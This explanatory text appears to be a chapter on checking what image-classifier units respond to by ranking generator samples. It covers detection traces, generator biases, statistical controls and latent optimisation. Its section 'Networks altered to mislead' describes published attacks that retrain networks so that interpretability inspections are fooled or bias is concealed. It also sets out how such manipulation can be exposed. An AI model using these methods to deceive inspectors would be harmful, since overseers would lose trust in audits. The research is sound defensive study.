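In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) averaged the strength of each frequency over sets of 10,000 images. StyleGAN's faces had stronger high frequencies than the photographs in FFHQ, and a grid of peaks that the photographs lacked. Images from four GANs trained on pictures of dogs also had artefacts, often including a similar grid.

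The cause appears to be upsampling. A GAN starts with a very small image and doubles its width several times. The simplest method copies each value into a two-by-two block, which leaves edges at regular intervals, and these produce peaks at particular frequencies. Frank and colleagues trained three versions of StyleGAN on bedrooms, changing only the upsampling method. Methods that smoothed more produced weaker artefacts.

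These traces can be very strong. A simple linear classifier could completely separate StyleGAN's faces from real ones using their frequencies, whereas the same kind of classifier reached only 76% accuracy on the raw pixels. The accuracy of people who tried to tell the two apart on a website reportedly peaked at around 75%.

Some traces are common to many generators. Wang and colleagues trained a detector on images from a single GAN, ProGAN, and tested it on images from others. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 98.5 on StyleGAN and 88.2 on BigGAN. The BigGAN score was 72.2 when they didn't blur and compress some of the training images. *Are GAN generated images easy to detect?* emphasises the differences between generators, describing invisible patterns that work like a fingerprint for each GAN architecture.

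### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Detectors still do well on the older generators that many ranking experiments use. *GenShield* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 94.9% on a benchmark that includes ProGAN, StyleGAN, BigGAN and early diffusion models.

Many published detectors fail on images from newer generators. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 126,600 images made by 26 generators from 2025 and 2026 and matched them with real images of similar subjects. They tested 15 detectors as published, and most had an accuracy close to 50%, which is chance. Three of the detectors caught at most 0.2% of the generated images.

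The traces had changed but were still detectable. When Ding and colleagues used 12,660 of the new images to retrain the detector from Wang's 2019 paper, its accuracy rose from 53% to 85%. Their own detector reached 88.5%, but only about 70% and 68% on two other collections, so much of what it had learned was specific to the generators or images in its training set.

Other recent detectors generalise better. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that its detector averages 96.1 across 33 generators, and 93.4 across the 14 released after December 2024. These figures are the probability, in percent, that the detector scores a random generated image higher than a random real one.

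For someone studying a classifier, the most relevant results come from networks that nobody designed as detectors. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) used DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network trained on a vast number of web images. They left it unchanged and trained only a single linear layer on its output, using images from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. This detector averaged 94.0% accuracy on four collections of images from social media and forums, compared with 63.6% for the same set-up using the older DINOv2. *Reading, Not Adapting* (2026) reached 91.2% across eight groups of benchmarks with a more elaborate method that also left DINOv3 unchanged.

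A single linear layer can only reweight the features it receives, so DINOv3's features must already differ between real and generated images. Zhou and colleagues think this is because DINOv3's training data included many generated images from the web, but they didn't test this by training a version without such images. DINOv3 did poorly at detecting real photographs that had only passed through the compression network used by many diffusion models, so it seems to respond to more than the traces this network leaves.

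A network may treat generated images differently from real ones even if its training data contained none. *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) found that real images form a compact cluster in CLIP's features, while most generated images lie outside it. But a linear layer on those features averaged only 62% at detecting generated images in the tests on social media and forum images.

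### When an invisible trace affects a ranking

A detector's success shows that a trace exists, but not that any particular unit responds to it. Even if a unit responds, the trace affects the ranking only if it is stronger in some generated images than in others, because adding the same amount to every image's score leaves the order unchanged.

Suppose a unit responds to an upsampling trace that is strongest in large smooth areas. Faces in front of plain backgrounds will rank highest. The researcher can see the backgrounds but not the trace, and will probably report that the unit responds to plain backgrounds, even though real photographs with plain backgrounds would not activate it.

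Research on image search provides the best evidence that invisible traces can raise a score. For *Invisible Relevance Bias*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) generated several images from each photograph's captions and kept the one most similar to the photograph. They then asked people whether the photograph or the generated image fitted the caption better. For one dataset, people chose the photograph 46% of the time and the generated image 14% of the time, and called the rest ties.

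Search models often had the opposite preference, though its strength varied greatly. FLAVA ranked the matching generated image first for 61% of captions and the matching photograph first for only 9%, while BEIT-3 ranked each kind first for about 40%.

To find the cause, Xu and colleagues retrained a search model to stop favouring generated images and measured how its internal code for each image changed. The changes were similar for images of very different subjects. When they applied the reverse change to the codes of real photographs, the original model ranked the photographs above the generated images. They concluded that generated images cause the model to encode some extra, invisible information that raises the score. The experiment is not conclusive, because the retraining had selected that change for its effect on the score, so reversing it should raise the score of almost any image.

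*Generative Ghost* (2025) found a similar bias towards generated videos in video search. In both cases the candidates included real and generated material. If the extra information is much the same in every generated image, it will matter more when a researcher compares generated images with photographs than when all the images come from one generator.

### Attributes that appear together

A generator can mislead even when every image looks flawless. Suppose a unit responds only to age, and a fifth of the generator's faces are older people. In real photographs, 25% of older people and 15% of younger people wear glasses, but the generator exaggerates this difference to 40% and 10%. A grid of 25 older faces will contain about ten pairs of glasses, compared with four in a random grid. With the real proportions, the figures would be about six and four, a difference few people would notice.

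Truncation, which moves samples towards the average face, may strengthen such associations. Grissom and colleagues cite research suggesting that generated faces reflect the racial imbalance of their training data and that truncation makes it worse.

Their own study shows that attributes that occur together are hard to separate, even in real photographs. They used the discriminator from a version of StyleGAN3 trained on FFHQ to score and rank the FFHQ photographs. They then had 300 people label a sample of the 100 highest and 100 lowest scorers by perceived race. Nearly three quarters of the top faces were labelled white and none Black, while Black faces were the largest group at the bottom.

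The top faces were also brighter. Grissom and colleagues measured each photograph's luminance, its brightness as people perceive it, from the average strengths of red, green and blue:

$$Y = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B.$$

The score rose roughly linearly with luminance. Luminance, skin tone and perceived race are correlated in these photographs, so the top 100 alone can't show which of them the discriminator responds to.

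For a second study, they collected 1,043 photographs from Google Image Search, showing men and women perceived as Asian, Black or white, with long or short hair. White men with short hair scored highest. Long hair lowered the scores of men, especially Black and white men, but made little difference for Asian and white women. When they estimated each colour's effect separately, red raised the score strongly, blue raised it less, and green lowered it.

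That last result is evidence against a simple preference for brightness, because green contributes most to luminance. It isn't conclusive, since the three colours tend to rise and fall together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Lighting in the web photographs may also have differed between groups. The study gives good evidence that the scores differ by perceived race, but weaker evidence about which visual property causes the difference.

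The ranking is also a poor guide to what the data contains. Very bright photographs and pink hair are both uncommon in FFHQ, yet pink hair appeared in many of the 100 highest-ranked samples. StyleGAN's average face is a white woman, but white men with short hair scored highest.

Grissom and colleagues call the preference for rare colours pathological, but there may be a simpler explanation. An ideal discriminator's output depends on how much more common an image is among photographs than among generated images. If the generator makes pink hair even more rarely than it occurs in FFHQ, pink hair is good evidence that a face is real, and faces with it should score highly. Grissom and colleagues scored only real photographs, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

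Using this discriminator as a filter before ranking would remove more dark-skinned and long-haired men than others, which could introduce a new tie.

### When the right image is missing

A generator that rarely makes fences can't reveal a unit that responds to fences, as with the church generator described earlier. The top-ranked images may instead share a different feature that looks like a convincing answer. For example, the discriminator gives photographs of people with pink hair some of its highest scores. If a researcher ranked images from a generator that never produces pink hair, the top 25 might all be bright faces with reddish tones. The description "bright and reddish" would be accurate for those images but would miss the discriminator's preference for pink hair.

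Research on model inversion, which tries to recover what a classifier has stored about its training data, has measured a related problem. A typical experiment generates images meant to resemble a particular person and counts an image as a success if a second classifier, trained on the same data, recognises that person. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) checked the images from 27 such experiments by asking Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose AI model, whether they showed the same person, or in some cases the same breed of dog, as real photographs.

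Many images failed this check, but the second classifier often accepted well over half of those, and in the worst case 99%. The reported success rates for some methods were 90% to 100%, but the rate according to Gemini never reached 80%.

The generator's training data strongly affected how often its images resembled the target. In one comparison, about a third did when the generator had trained on FFHQ, but fewer than 2% did when it had trained on faces from works of art. The second classifier still accepted 72% of the art generator's images. Gemini wrongly matched about 4% of real photographs of different people, so the art generator's true rate of resemblance could be zero.

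These images came from optimisation, which Ho and colleagues blame for many of the false successes, so the error rates don't apply directly to ranked random samples. For comparison, they paired random FFHQ photographs with random names, and the second classifier accepted fewer than 1% of the pairs. But they hadn't selected those photographs for high scores. The second classifier would accept the best match for a name among 10,000 photographs more often, even if it showed someone else.

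A high score from a second classifier trained on the same photographs is weak evidence that the ranked images show the right thing.

### Faces that are more typical than real ones

Generated faces can also look too normal. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) showed 124 people real and StyleGAN2-generated white faces and asked which were human. They judged 66% of the generated faces to be human, but only 51% of the real ones. Four of the five faces most often judged human were generated, and four of the five most often judged artificial were real.

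The generated faces were screened for obvious flaws, such as extra faces in the background, so the result applies to StyleGAN2 faces that pass such a screen, not to the model's unfiltered output.

Miller and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 315 participants judged 70% of white generated faces and 52% of white real faces to be human. For faces of other races, both figures were about 51%. The researchers suggest that this racial difference arose because about 69% of the faces in StyleGAN2's training data were white, which would make its white faces especially average. Testing that would require training generators on different mixtures of faces, which they propose for future research.

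In a second experiment, 610 other people rated the same faces on 14 qualities without being told that any were artificial. They rated the generated faces as more average, familiar and attractive than the real ones, and less memorable. People judging whether the faces were real tended to take well-proportioned features as a sign of a real person, although these were more common in the generated faces. Proportion contributed more to their mistakes than any other quality.

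The ratings contained enough information to tell the faces apart. A computer model that used only the average ratings classified 188 of the 200 faces correctly. People could see the relevant differences but often drew the wrong conclusion from them.

A researcher comparing a grid of generated faces with ordinary photographs could make a similar mistake. The generated faces would look more regular and be harder to remember, and the researcher might conclude that the unit responds to regular features, even though a random grid from the same generator would look just as regular. But if a unit does respond to typical faces, it may score generated faces higher than real ones, as the participants did, even though the generated faces have no visible flaws.

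### When the generator makes the wrong thing

Researchers who ask a generator for a particular kind of image usually treat the request as the image's correct label. McDuff, Ma and colleagues checked this assumption before testing two commercial face classifiers in *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models* (2019). They trained a GAN to generate faces of men and women from four regional groups, sampled 400 faces, and asked five people to label each face's gender and rate its quality.

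Most of the five raters disagreed with the requested gender for seven of the 400 faces (1.75%). The average quality rating was 3.39 out of 5, with no significant difference between groups. McDuff and colleagues then used the generator to test two classifiers. IBM's got the gender wrong for 8.3% of faces, and SightEngine's for 2.8%.

IBM's error rate was well above the generator's, but SightEngine's was not. With only 400 faces checked, the generator's true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%, so generator errors alone might account for all of SightEngine's apparent mistakes.

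The results for separate groups need the same check. IBM's classifier got the gender wrong for 20% of Northeast Asian faces, and SightEngine's for 5.9%. Each regional group had 100 faces in the original check, so if all seven of the generator's errors were in the Northeast Asian group, its error rate there would be 7%. That could explain SightEngine's result but is far too low to explain IBM's.

Ranking makes these errors much more important. Suppose a researcher asks this generator for 10,000 faces of men and ranks them by a classifier's "woman" output to find out which men it mistakes for women. At an error rate of 1.75%, about 175 of the faces will look like women to most people. A good classifier will give those faces the highest scores, and there are enough of them to fill the grid of 25 seven times. The researcher would then record 25 mistakes by the classifier, although it had classified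 all 25 faces correctly.

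## Checking whether a pattern belongs to the classifier

Suppose a researcher ranks 10,000 faces from one generator by the activation of a unit in a CelebA classifier, and 60 of the top 100 wear glasses. The unit may respond to glasses, or the pattern may come from how the generator makes faces. Five checks help to distinguish these explanations. It makes sense to start with the easiest, because the later ones need a second generator, a set of photographs or careful editing.

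### A random set from the same generator

The researcher first counts the glasses in 100 faces picked at random from the same 10,000. Suppose there are 20. With $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ for the two shares and $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the sizes of the sets, a 95% confidence interval for the difference is

$$\hat p_1 - \hat p_2 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

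The difference is 40 percentage points, and the interval runs from 28 to 52. The formula assumes independent draws, which is very nearly true of the top images in a plain ranking but not of images found by splitting.

So neither chance nor the generator's overall rate of glasses explains the pattern well. But the interval only covers what would happen if the researcher repeated the run with the same generator. Drawing more samples would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't tell the researcher any more about real photographs.

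The interval also overstates the evidence if the researcher noticed the glasses only after looking at the grid. Testing all 40 CelebA attributes at the 5% level would produce about two apparent differences even if the unit responded to none of them. The researcher can fix this by drawing another 10,000 faces and counting only glasses.

People find patterns in random sets too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), annotators looked at groups of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were random or the ones that most activated a neuron in BERT, a language model. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the high-activation groups, but also in 14% of the random ones, and they disagreed about another 38% of the random ones. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 groups, while another found 40 patterns in 25 groups. The person counting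 glasses should therefore not know which set each face came from.

Bolukbasi and colleagues included another control that would be easy to copy with images. They ranked sentences by random combinations of BERT's neurons, and both annotators found patterns in 82% of the resulting groups. A clear pattern is weak evidence that a particular neuron is a meaningful part of the network, because random combinations of neurons produce patterns just as often.

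The same kind of comparison works for a classifier's mistakes. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) used Imagen, a text-to-image model, to generate pictures from plain prompts such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". They recorded how often ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, misclassified the pictures. They then used a captioning model to describe the misclassified pictures, and used the descriptions as prompts for new ones.

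With the plain prompt, the classifier labelled 0.0014% of the flies as bees. Adding "it is on a flower" raised this to 0.72%, about 500 times as high. For crayfish, adding "it is in a net" raised the share labelled as chainlink fences from 0.00047% to 1.73%. An error rate of 0.72% would look unremarkable without the plain prompt's rate for comparison. The 0.72% rate came from new pictures, so it was also a fair test of whether the description applied beyond the mistakes that suggested it.

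### Several kinds of image in one set

A top set can contain several kinds of image that have little in common. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) showed in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that CaffeNet's "grocery store" output responds to rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. Someone looking for one feature shared by all three might find none, or settle on a trivial one.

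To separate the kinds, they took the roughly 1,300 training images of a class and recorded 4,096 values for each from a late layer of the network. They reduced these values to 50 numbers and then to two with t-SNE, which places similar images close together. They then divided the resulting map into ten clusters. For internal units, they replaced the images of one class with the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated each unit most. Units in every layer responded to several kinds of image, and units in higher layers responded to more.

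Nguyen and colleagues then averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and used the average as the starting point for activation maximisation. This produced, for example, separate images of red and green peppers, whereas earlier methods tended to blend the two. Ranking samples makes the optimisation unnecessary, because the clusters already consist of finished images.

The researcher chooses the number of clusters, so a method set to find ten will return ten even if the images are all of one kind. One safeguard is to cluster the top-ranked images together with an equal number of random samples from the generator. If a cluster contains similar numbers of images from both sets, it probably reflects the variety of the generator's output and not what the unit responds to.

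The opposite mistake is to give several units the same description. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) optimised Stable Diffusion's images for individual neurons in an ImageNet classifier. Four of the neurons responded to water, but each responded strongly only to its own kind of water and not to the images made for the other three. Describing all four as "water" would be correct but would miss the differences between them. Running one unit's top images through its neighbours takes little compute and can reveal such cases.

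In the example with glasses, suppose the 100 top faces fall into two clusters, older people with glasses and older people without. Ninety of the faces look over 60, compared with 18 of the random ones. This suggests that the classifier may respond to age rather than glasses, which the researcher can test with the images they already have. Of the 18 older faces in the random set, 11 (61%) wear glasses. That is about the same share as in the top set, so the ranking has not favoured glasses among older faces.

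With only eighteen faces, the 95% interval for that share runs from 39% to 80%. The researcher could narrow it by finding more older faces among the 10,000. But even a precise figure would apply only to this generator, which generates most older people with glasses.

### A generator of different design and data

The next step is to repeat the run with a generator that has a different architecture and was trained on different photographs. Suppose the counts are as follows.

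| | Glasses in top 100 | Glasses in random 100 | Older faces in top 100 | Older faces in random 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generator | 60 | 20 | 90 | 18 |
| Second generator | 25 | 20 | 88 | 20 |

With the second generator, the difference for glasses is 5 points, with an interval from −7 to 17. That interval includes zero but also allows for a modest effect, so it doesn't show that glasses make no difference. Comparing the generators directly is more informative. The difference is 40 points with the first generator, and the 35-point gap between the two has an interval from 18 to 52. Much of the first result therefore depended on the generator. The preference for older faces is about equally strong with both generators.

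Two generators can also disagree because one of them cannot make what the unit responds to. Here both produce glasses at the same rate, so a shortage of glasses in one generator can't explain the disagreement. The second generator might still make only thin wire frames when the unit responds to thick ones. The researcher should check that the two top sets reach similar activations. If the second generator's best images score much lower, its grid shows only weak matches and provides little evidence about the first grid.

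The BERT study shows that examples from a single source can be misleadingly convincing. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked sentences from several datasets by how strongly they activated neuron 221 in the last layer. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and reported events such as an air battle in 1940, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Any one of these sets alone would have supported a confident description of the neuron. Across four datasets, the neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

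They trace the effect partly to the way BERT represents sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, distinct enough that a linear classifier could tell which dataset a sentence came from. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences that score highest on a neuron are often close together too, so they resemble one another whether or not the neuron encodes what they share.

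Images from different generators could behave in the same way, since linear detectors can often tell generated images from real ones using a vision network's features. But Bolukbasi and colleagues studied one language model and annotated only 25 neurons, so their figure of 2.5 patterns may not apply to image classifiers. Some of the disagreement also came from comparing strong examples with weaker ones. In 62% of comparisons between two datasets, the ten highest-scoring sentences from one all scored higher than the top ten from the other.

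Looking at the whole range of activations is less fragile. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each dataset into fifths by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. Within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of the neuron-word combinations showed a steady trend, but only 1.9% did in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce, since random ordering gives a steady trend 1.7% of the time in one dataset and almost never in all four. So some neurons have a consistent relationship to particular words, and using several datasets is a way to find them. A researcher could count glasses in each fifth of each generator's output in the same way.

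Agreement between two generators is weaker evidence that a pattern belongs to the classifier if the generators are not independent. Two models trained on FFHQ will share its correlations, and two that enlarge images in similar ways may leave similar traces. Wiles and colleagues repeated their tests with two text-to-image models other than Imagen, using 30 images per prompt. With DALL·E 2, the number of flies that the classifier called bees rose from none to nine when the prompt mentioned a flower. With Stable Diffusion, failures on crayfish rose from four to 16 when the prompt mentioned a net, but failures on flies rose only from one to two when it mentioned a flower. Wiles and colleagues describe the results as similar, although the finding about flies barely reappeared with Stable Diffusion.

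### Top-scoring real photographs

Ranking real photographs removes the generator from the experiment. The classifier's held-out test images are a good choice, because their labels can make the counting automatic. Suppose we rank 20,000 CelebA photographs, and 13 of the top 100 show people wearing glasses, compared with 6% of the whole set. This excess is much smaller than the one found with the first generator. Suppose also that 85 of the 100 show older people, and that 13% of all the older people in the set wear glasses. Age can then account for the excess here too.

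Real photographs can't show whether age is the whole explanation, because older people wear glasses more often. They also can't rule out a pattern that is rare in the dataset.

To test for such a pattern, the researcher can look for suitable photographs elsewhere. Augustin and colleagues did so after generating images on which two classifiers disagreed. One was CLIP, which classified each image by comparing it with the class names, and the other had been trained on ImageNet in the usual way. The generated images suggested that CLIP mistakes waffles for waffle irons and stone bridges for steel arch bridges. They then searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, and found real photographs on which CLIP made the same errors. They also measured how common the bridge error was in ImageNet's validation set, where CLIP labelled 14% of the viaduct images as steel arch bridges.

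A handful of photographs can prove that an error happens, but not that a particular feature makes it more likely. Wiles and colleagues compared 30 photographs from Google Image Search for "fly" with 30 for "fly on flower". The classifier labelled none of the first group as bees and two of the second. If flowers made no difference, both errors would fall in the second group about a quarter of the time. For crayfish, the number labelled as chainlink fences rose from zero to four when the search included a net, which would happen about 6% of the time by chance. The thousands of generated images provide much more of the evidence.

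However, the generated images were much easier for the classifier than real ones. It misclassified 0.48% of the flies Imagen generated but 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test set. Wiles and colleagues suggest that generated images may be more typical, which fits what other researchers have found with faces. The error rates on generated images are therefore useful for comparing prompts but not for predicting how often the classifier will fail in use.

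They also report that about 9% of Imagen's crayfish were blue, compared with an estimated one in 10,000 real crayfish. A ranking could easily fill a grid with blue crayfish, but even if the unit does respond to the colour, that response would almost never matter in practice. A feature can also be too rare in generated images, and this hid a failure from their automatic search. The search found that a green background makes the classifier more likely to mistake a Persian cat for a snow leopard, but snow, which they tried by hand, produced the error five times as often.

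Geirhos and colleagues designed a check for optimised images that could also be useful here. An image of a cat should activate many of the same units as other images of cats. They measured how similar the activations in each layer were for two real images of the same class and for two of different classes, then compared both with the activations for optimised images. The network processed the optimised images along largely different paths from real ones. If a generator's top-ranked volcanoes resembled real volcanoes only in the final layer, they would probably be reaching their high scores in a different way from real volcanoes.

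### Changing the attribute alone

The most direct test is to take a photograph, change one attribute and measure the activation again. Suppose the researcher uses an image editor to add glasses to 200 real faces and compares each edited photograph with its original. The person's age, the lighting and the background stay the same. If activation increases by 0.05 on average and the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.6, the 95% interval for the average runs from −0.03 to 0.13.

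Whether that is small depends on how much the unit's activation usually varies. If the activation has a standard deviation of 1.5 across ordinary photographs, even the top of the interval is less than a tenth of that. Suppose making the same people look older raises the activation by 2.1. The researcher can then say that the unit responds to signs of age, and that the glasses appeared in the first grid because the generator put them on older people. The researcher would need further edits to find out whether grey hair or wrinkles matter more.

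A classifier can learn to use glasses as evidence of age. *Explaining in Style* (2021) found a case of this with StylEx, a system that looks for attributes that change a classifier's output. StylEx combines a version of StyleGAN2 with an encoder that converts a real photograph into the generator's internal values. It changes these values one at a time, regenerates the image, and records the change in the class's logit, averaged over many images. When participants in a user study described the most influential change for an age classifier in a few words, they all used the word "glasses".

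StylEx normally gives its generator the classifier's output for each training image and trains it to produce an image that gets a similar output. The table shows how often changing up to ten attributes reversed the classifier's decision when the generator was trained with and without the classifier.

| Classifier | Trained with the classifier | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% |
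| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Healthy or diseased leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Eye disease in retinal images | 100% | 0% |

For faces, an ordinary generator did almost as well. For the retinal images, it produced only healthy eyes, so no edit could add signs of disease. Training the generator with the classifier solves this problem, but the images then depend on the classifier, as with ProbeGAN. A change that looks like glasses may come with a subtler change that the classifier also responds to. Adding glasses by other means would be a worthwhile check on an important result.

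Any edit can leave traces in the photograph. A control edit of about the same size, such as adding a headband, shows how much the unit reacts to editing in general. If the editing tool passes the photograph through a generator, the right baseline is the generator's reconstruction without the glasses, because reconstruction alone can change the classifier's response.

An edit can also miss a real effect. Many internal units return zero for every input below a threshold, so the effect of glasses could stay hidden unless something else brings the unit close to that threshold. The researcher can avoid this by measuring the value before the network sets it to zero, or by using photographs that already activate the unit moderately. Glasses might also matter only on older faces, and averaging over all ages would then dilute the effect.

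Augustin and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to edit real photographs, raising or lowering the activation of one classifier neuron at a time, with a penalty for altering the main object. For a neuron associated with the class "fiddler crab", raising the activation made the background sandier and lowering it removed the sand. For a neuron associated with "prairie chicken", raising the activation added dry grass and lowering it removed the grass. The animals hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in the class changed greatly.

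In another test, they edited a photograph of a fireboat to increase the activation of a combination of neurons associated with great white sharks. The edit changed the surface of the water, and the classifier labelled the picture "great white shark", although the boat was still visible and no part of a shark had appeared. This is strong evidence that the background alone can produce that label.

Such edits are good for suggesting hypotheses because nobody has to think of sand in advance. But the search may change several things in the background at once, including things people don't notice. Adding sand with a separate tool would be a stricter test of whether sand is responsible.

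### Networks altered to mislead

The checks so far assume that nobody has tried to hide what the network does, but a company facing an inspection might have a reason to. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* that a developer can replace a unit's top-activating photographs while leaving the classifier's predictions almost the same.

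They retrained AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, to change the activations in a chosen layer while keeping the network's outputs close to the original's. One version of the attack pushed each unit's activations on its top ten images towards zero. The other pushed activations on 100 goldfish photographs above those on all other images, and goldfish then took some or all of the top ten places for many units in the layer. AlexNet's accuracy stayed at about 56%. The changed responses also extended to photographs that the attack had not used, so ranking new images would not necessarily reveal the change.

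The grid of goldfish accurately shows what the altered units respond to most strongly, but it doesn't explain their responses to other images. The order of the other photographs changed much less. The average rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A researcher who also looked at images from the middle of the ranking would have a good chance of finding the original preference.

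Nanfack and colleagues also tried to conceal bias. They chose 200 units whose automatic descriptions mentioned people and retrained the network so that images of men and women activated them more equally. Afterwards, more of the units had a balanced mix of men and women among their top images, but the classifier was about as biased as before. The gap between how often it recognised male and female baseball players fell from 77 percentage points to 73. Measuring the classifier's errors on labelled images of men and women exposes this bias directly, which a ranking of units cannot do.

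These attacks left the images from pixel-based activation maximisation largely unchanged. One unit's optimised image still suggested cats even though most of its top photographs showed goldfish. Someone who used both methods would have noticed the conflict.

*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the reverse attack. The attack alters how a unit responds to the noisy, unnatural images that an optimiser passes through, so that the search ends at a picture the attacker chose. One example was a weapon detector trained to label assault rifles as harmless. After the attack, the optimised image for its "assault rifle" feature looked like a penguin, although the feature still picked out rifles perfectly.

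Ranking real images revealed the manipulation. About 91 of the 100 test images that most activated the feature were the same before and after the attack, and none showed that kind of penguin. In a second test, which made a "wolf spider" unit look as if it responded to Dalmatians, about 72 of the 100 stayed the same, but a Dalmatian ranked first after the attack. A researcher using best-of-$N$ on those photographs would have seen only the Dalmatian. Bareeva and colleagues caution that the check depends on labelled test data and may work less well on unusual inputs.

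Comparing the two methods is no longer a reliable defence, because *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) describes an attack, ProxPulse, that misled both at once. ProxPulse raises a layer's activations for a few target photographs and for all images close to them in pixel values, which gives the optimiser a region of high activation to move into. AlexNet and the newer ResNet-50 lost less than one percentage point of accuracy under the attack.

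However, anyone who looked at several units would notice ProxPulse, because most units in the attacked layer ended up with the same top images and near-identical optimised ones. In one of AlexNet's layers, the rank correlation with the original order was −0.28, so the attack had changed what the units do as well as how they appear. Nanfack and colleagues also almost completely undid the change to one unit's optimised image by removing most of the weaker connections leading to it. They then designed a second attack that misleads people who study those connections.

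*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends the problem to another kind of explanation. It reports that an attacker can manipulate the maps meant to show which parts of an image CLIP relied on, without changing CLIP's predictions.

None of these attacks targeted samples from a generator, but an older design could probably be adapted to do so. Geirhos and colleagues built a unit that responds to feathers in natural images and to doughnuts in optimised ones. A small detector inside the network identifies the kind of image with 99.5% accuracy and switches the unit between the two behaviours. A program can tell StyleGAN's faces from photographs just as easily, so a developer who knew which generator an inspector would use could install a detector for its images instead. Every generated grid would then show the planted pattern, and the random comparison would appear to confirm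 it. Images from a second generator might not trigger the detector, and ranking unaltered photographs would show the unit's real behaviour.

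## Sampling compared with optimisation and with real images

To see what a unit responds to, a researcher can rank photographs, rank generated samples, or build an image with an optimiser. Optimising pixels directly tends to produce noise or scattered fragments, as in the earlier bell pepper example. Latent optimisation is a stronger alternative to sampling because it also uses a generator, but it searches for a latent vector that the unit responds to strongly instead of drawing many at random.

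### How latent optimisation works

The search looks for the latent vector

$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \; a(G(z)) + \lambda \log p(z).$$

$a(G(z))$ is the unit's activation. The term $\log p(z)$ is higher for vectors that are more probable under the prior, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

1. Draw a starting vector $z$ from the prior.
2. Generate the image $G(z)$ and compute the unit's activation.
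3. Work backwards through the classifier to find how each pixel affects the activation, then through the generator to find how each latent number affects the pixels.
4. Move the latent vector slightly in the direction that raises the objective, and return to step 2.

With a normal prior, $\log p(z)$ is $-\lVert z \rVert^2/2$ plus a constant. For a step size $\eta$, each update is therefore

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta \left( \frac{\partial a(G(z))}{\partial z} - \lambda z \right),$$

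and the penalty pulls every number in the vector towards zero.

Suppose the activation rises by 1 for every unit moved along one latent direction and ignores all the others. The objective is highest at a distance of $1/\lambda$ from the origin. With $\lambda = 0.26$, the search ends 3.85 units away, about as far as the best of 10,000 random samples. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it ends 1,000 units away, far beyond any input used to train the generator.

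Even the search with $\lambda = 0.26$ doesn't end at a typical sample. The penalty also shrinks StyleGAN's other 511 coordinates to zero, so the final vector has a length of 3.85, compared with about 22.6 for a random vector. Stopping early reduces this shrinkage, because the vector keeps much of its random starting point.

Szabó and colleagues started every search at StyleGAN2's average face and penalised the squared distance from it. When the penalty weight $\lambda$ was small, the faces looked like caricatures. Repeated runs gave similar faces, but some consistent features, such as the person's gender, could be artefacts of the search. The starting point may explain this. If a unit responds to thick eyebrows and ignores gender, nothing pushes the face away from the gender it started with. A ranking for the same unit would include men and women in roughly the generator's usual proportions,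 unless thick eyebrows are more common in one group.

Some variants need only the images' scores. XDream evolves its codes with a genetic algorithm. Another evolutionary method, CMA-ES, draws a population of latent vectors from a normal distribution, scores the images they generate, and then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the vectors that scored best.

A newer approach avoids a separate search for each image. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, train a network to rearrange CLIP's image features so that images with high activations cluster around one point and those with low activations around another. They then move an image's code towards the high-activation point and pass the result to a diffusion model. In a test on seven brain regions, this raised the predicted response more than a leading earlier method in three regions, less in three and equally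 in one. It lowered responses more effectively in all seven.

### Deep generator networks

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) applied latent optimisation to CaffeNet and several other classifiers in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. Their generator reconstructs a photograph from the features that a late layer of CaffeNet computes for it. The search adjusts these features until the generated image strongly activates a chosen neuron.

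This generator has no prior over its inputs, so a researcher can't draw random samples from it and rank them. To keep the features plausible, Nguyen and colleagues used a small penalty on their size and clipped each one to a range based on its values for real photographs. Clipping substantially improved the images. The researchers chose the penalty, step size and number of steps by looking at the results. They found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognisable its image was, so a researcher can't use the activation alone to decide when to stop.

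They argue that such images can reduce the ambiguity of photographs like the bird on a branch. If an image built from scratch for the "lawn mower" neuron contains grass, they are more confident that the neuron has learned to use grass. But the generator also learned from ImageNet, where lawn mowers often appear on grass, so it might add grass whether or not the neuron responds to it.

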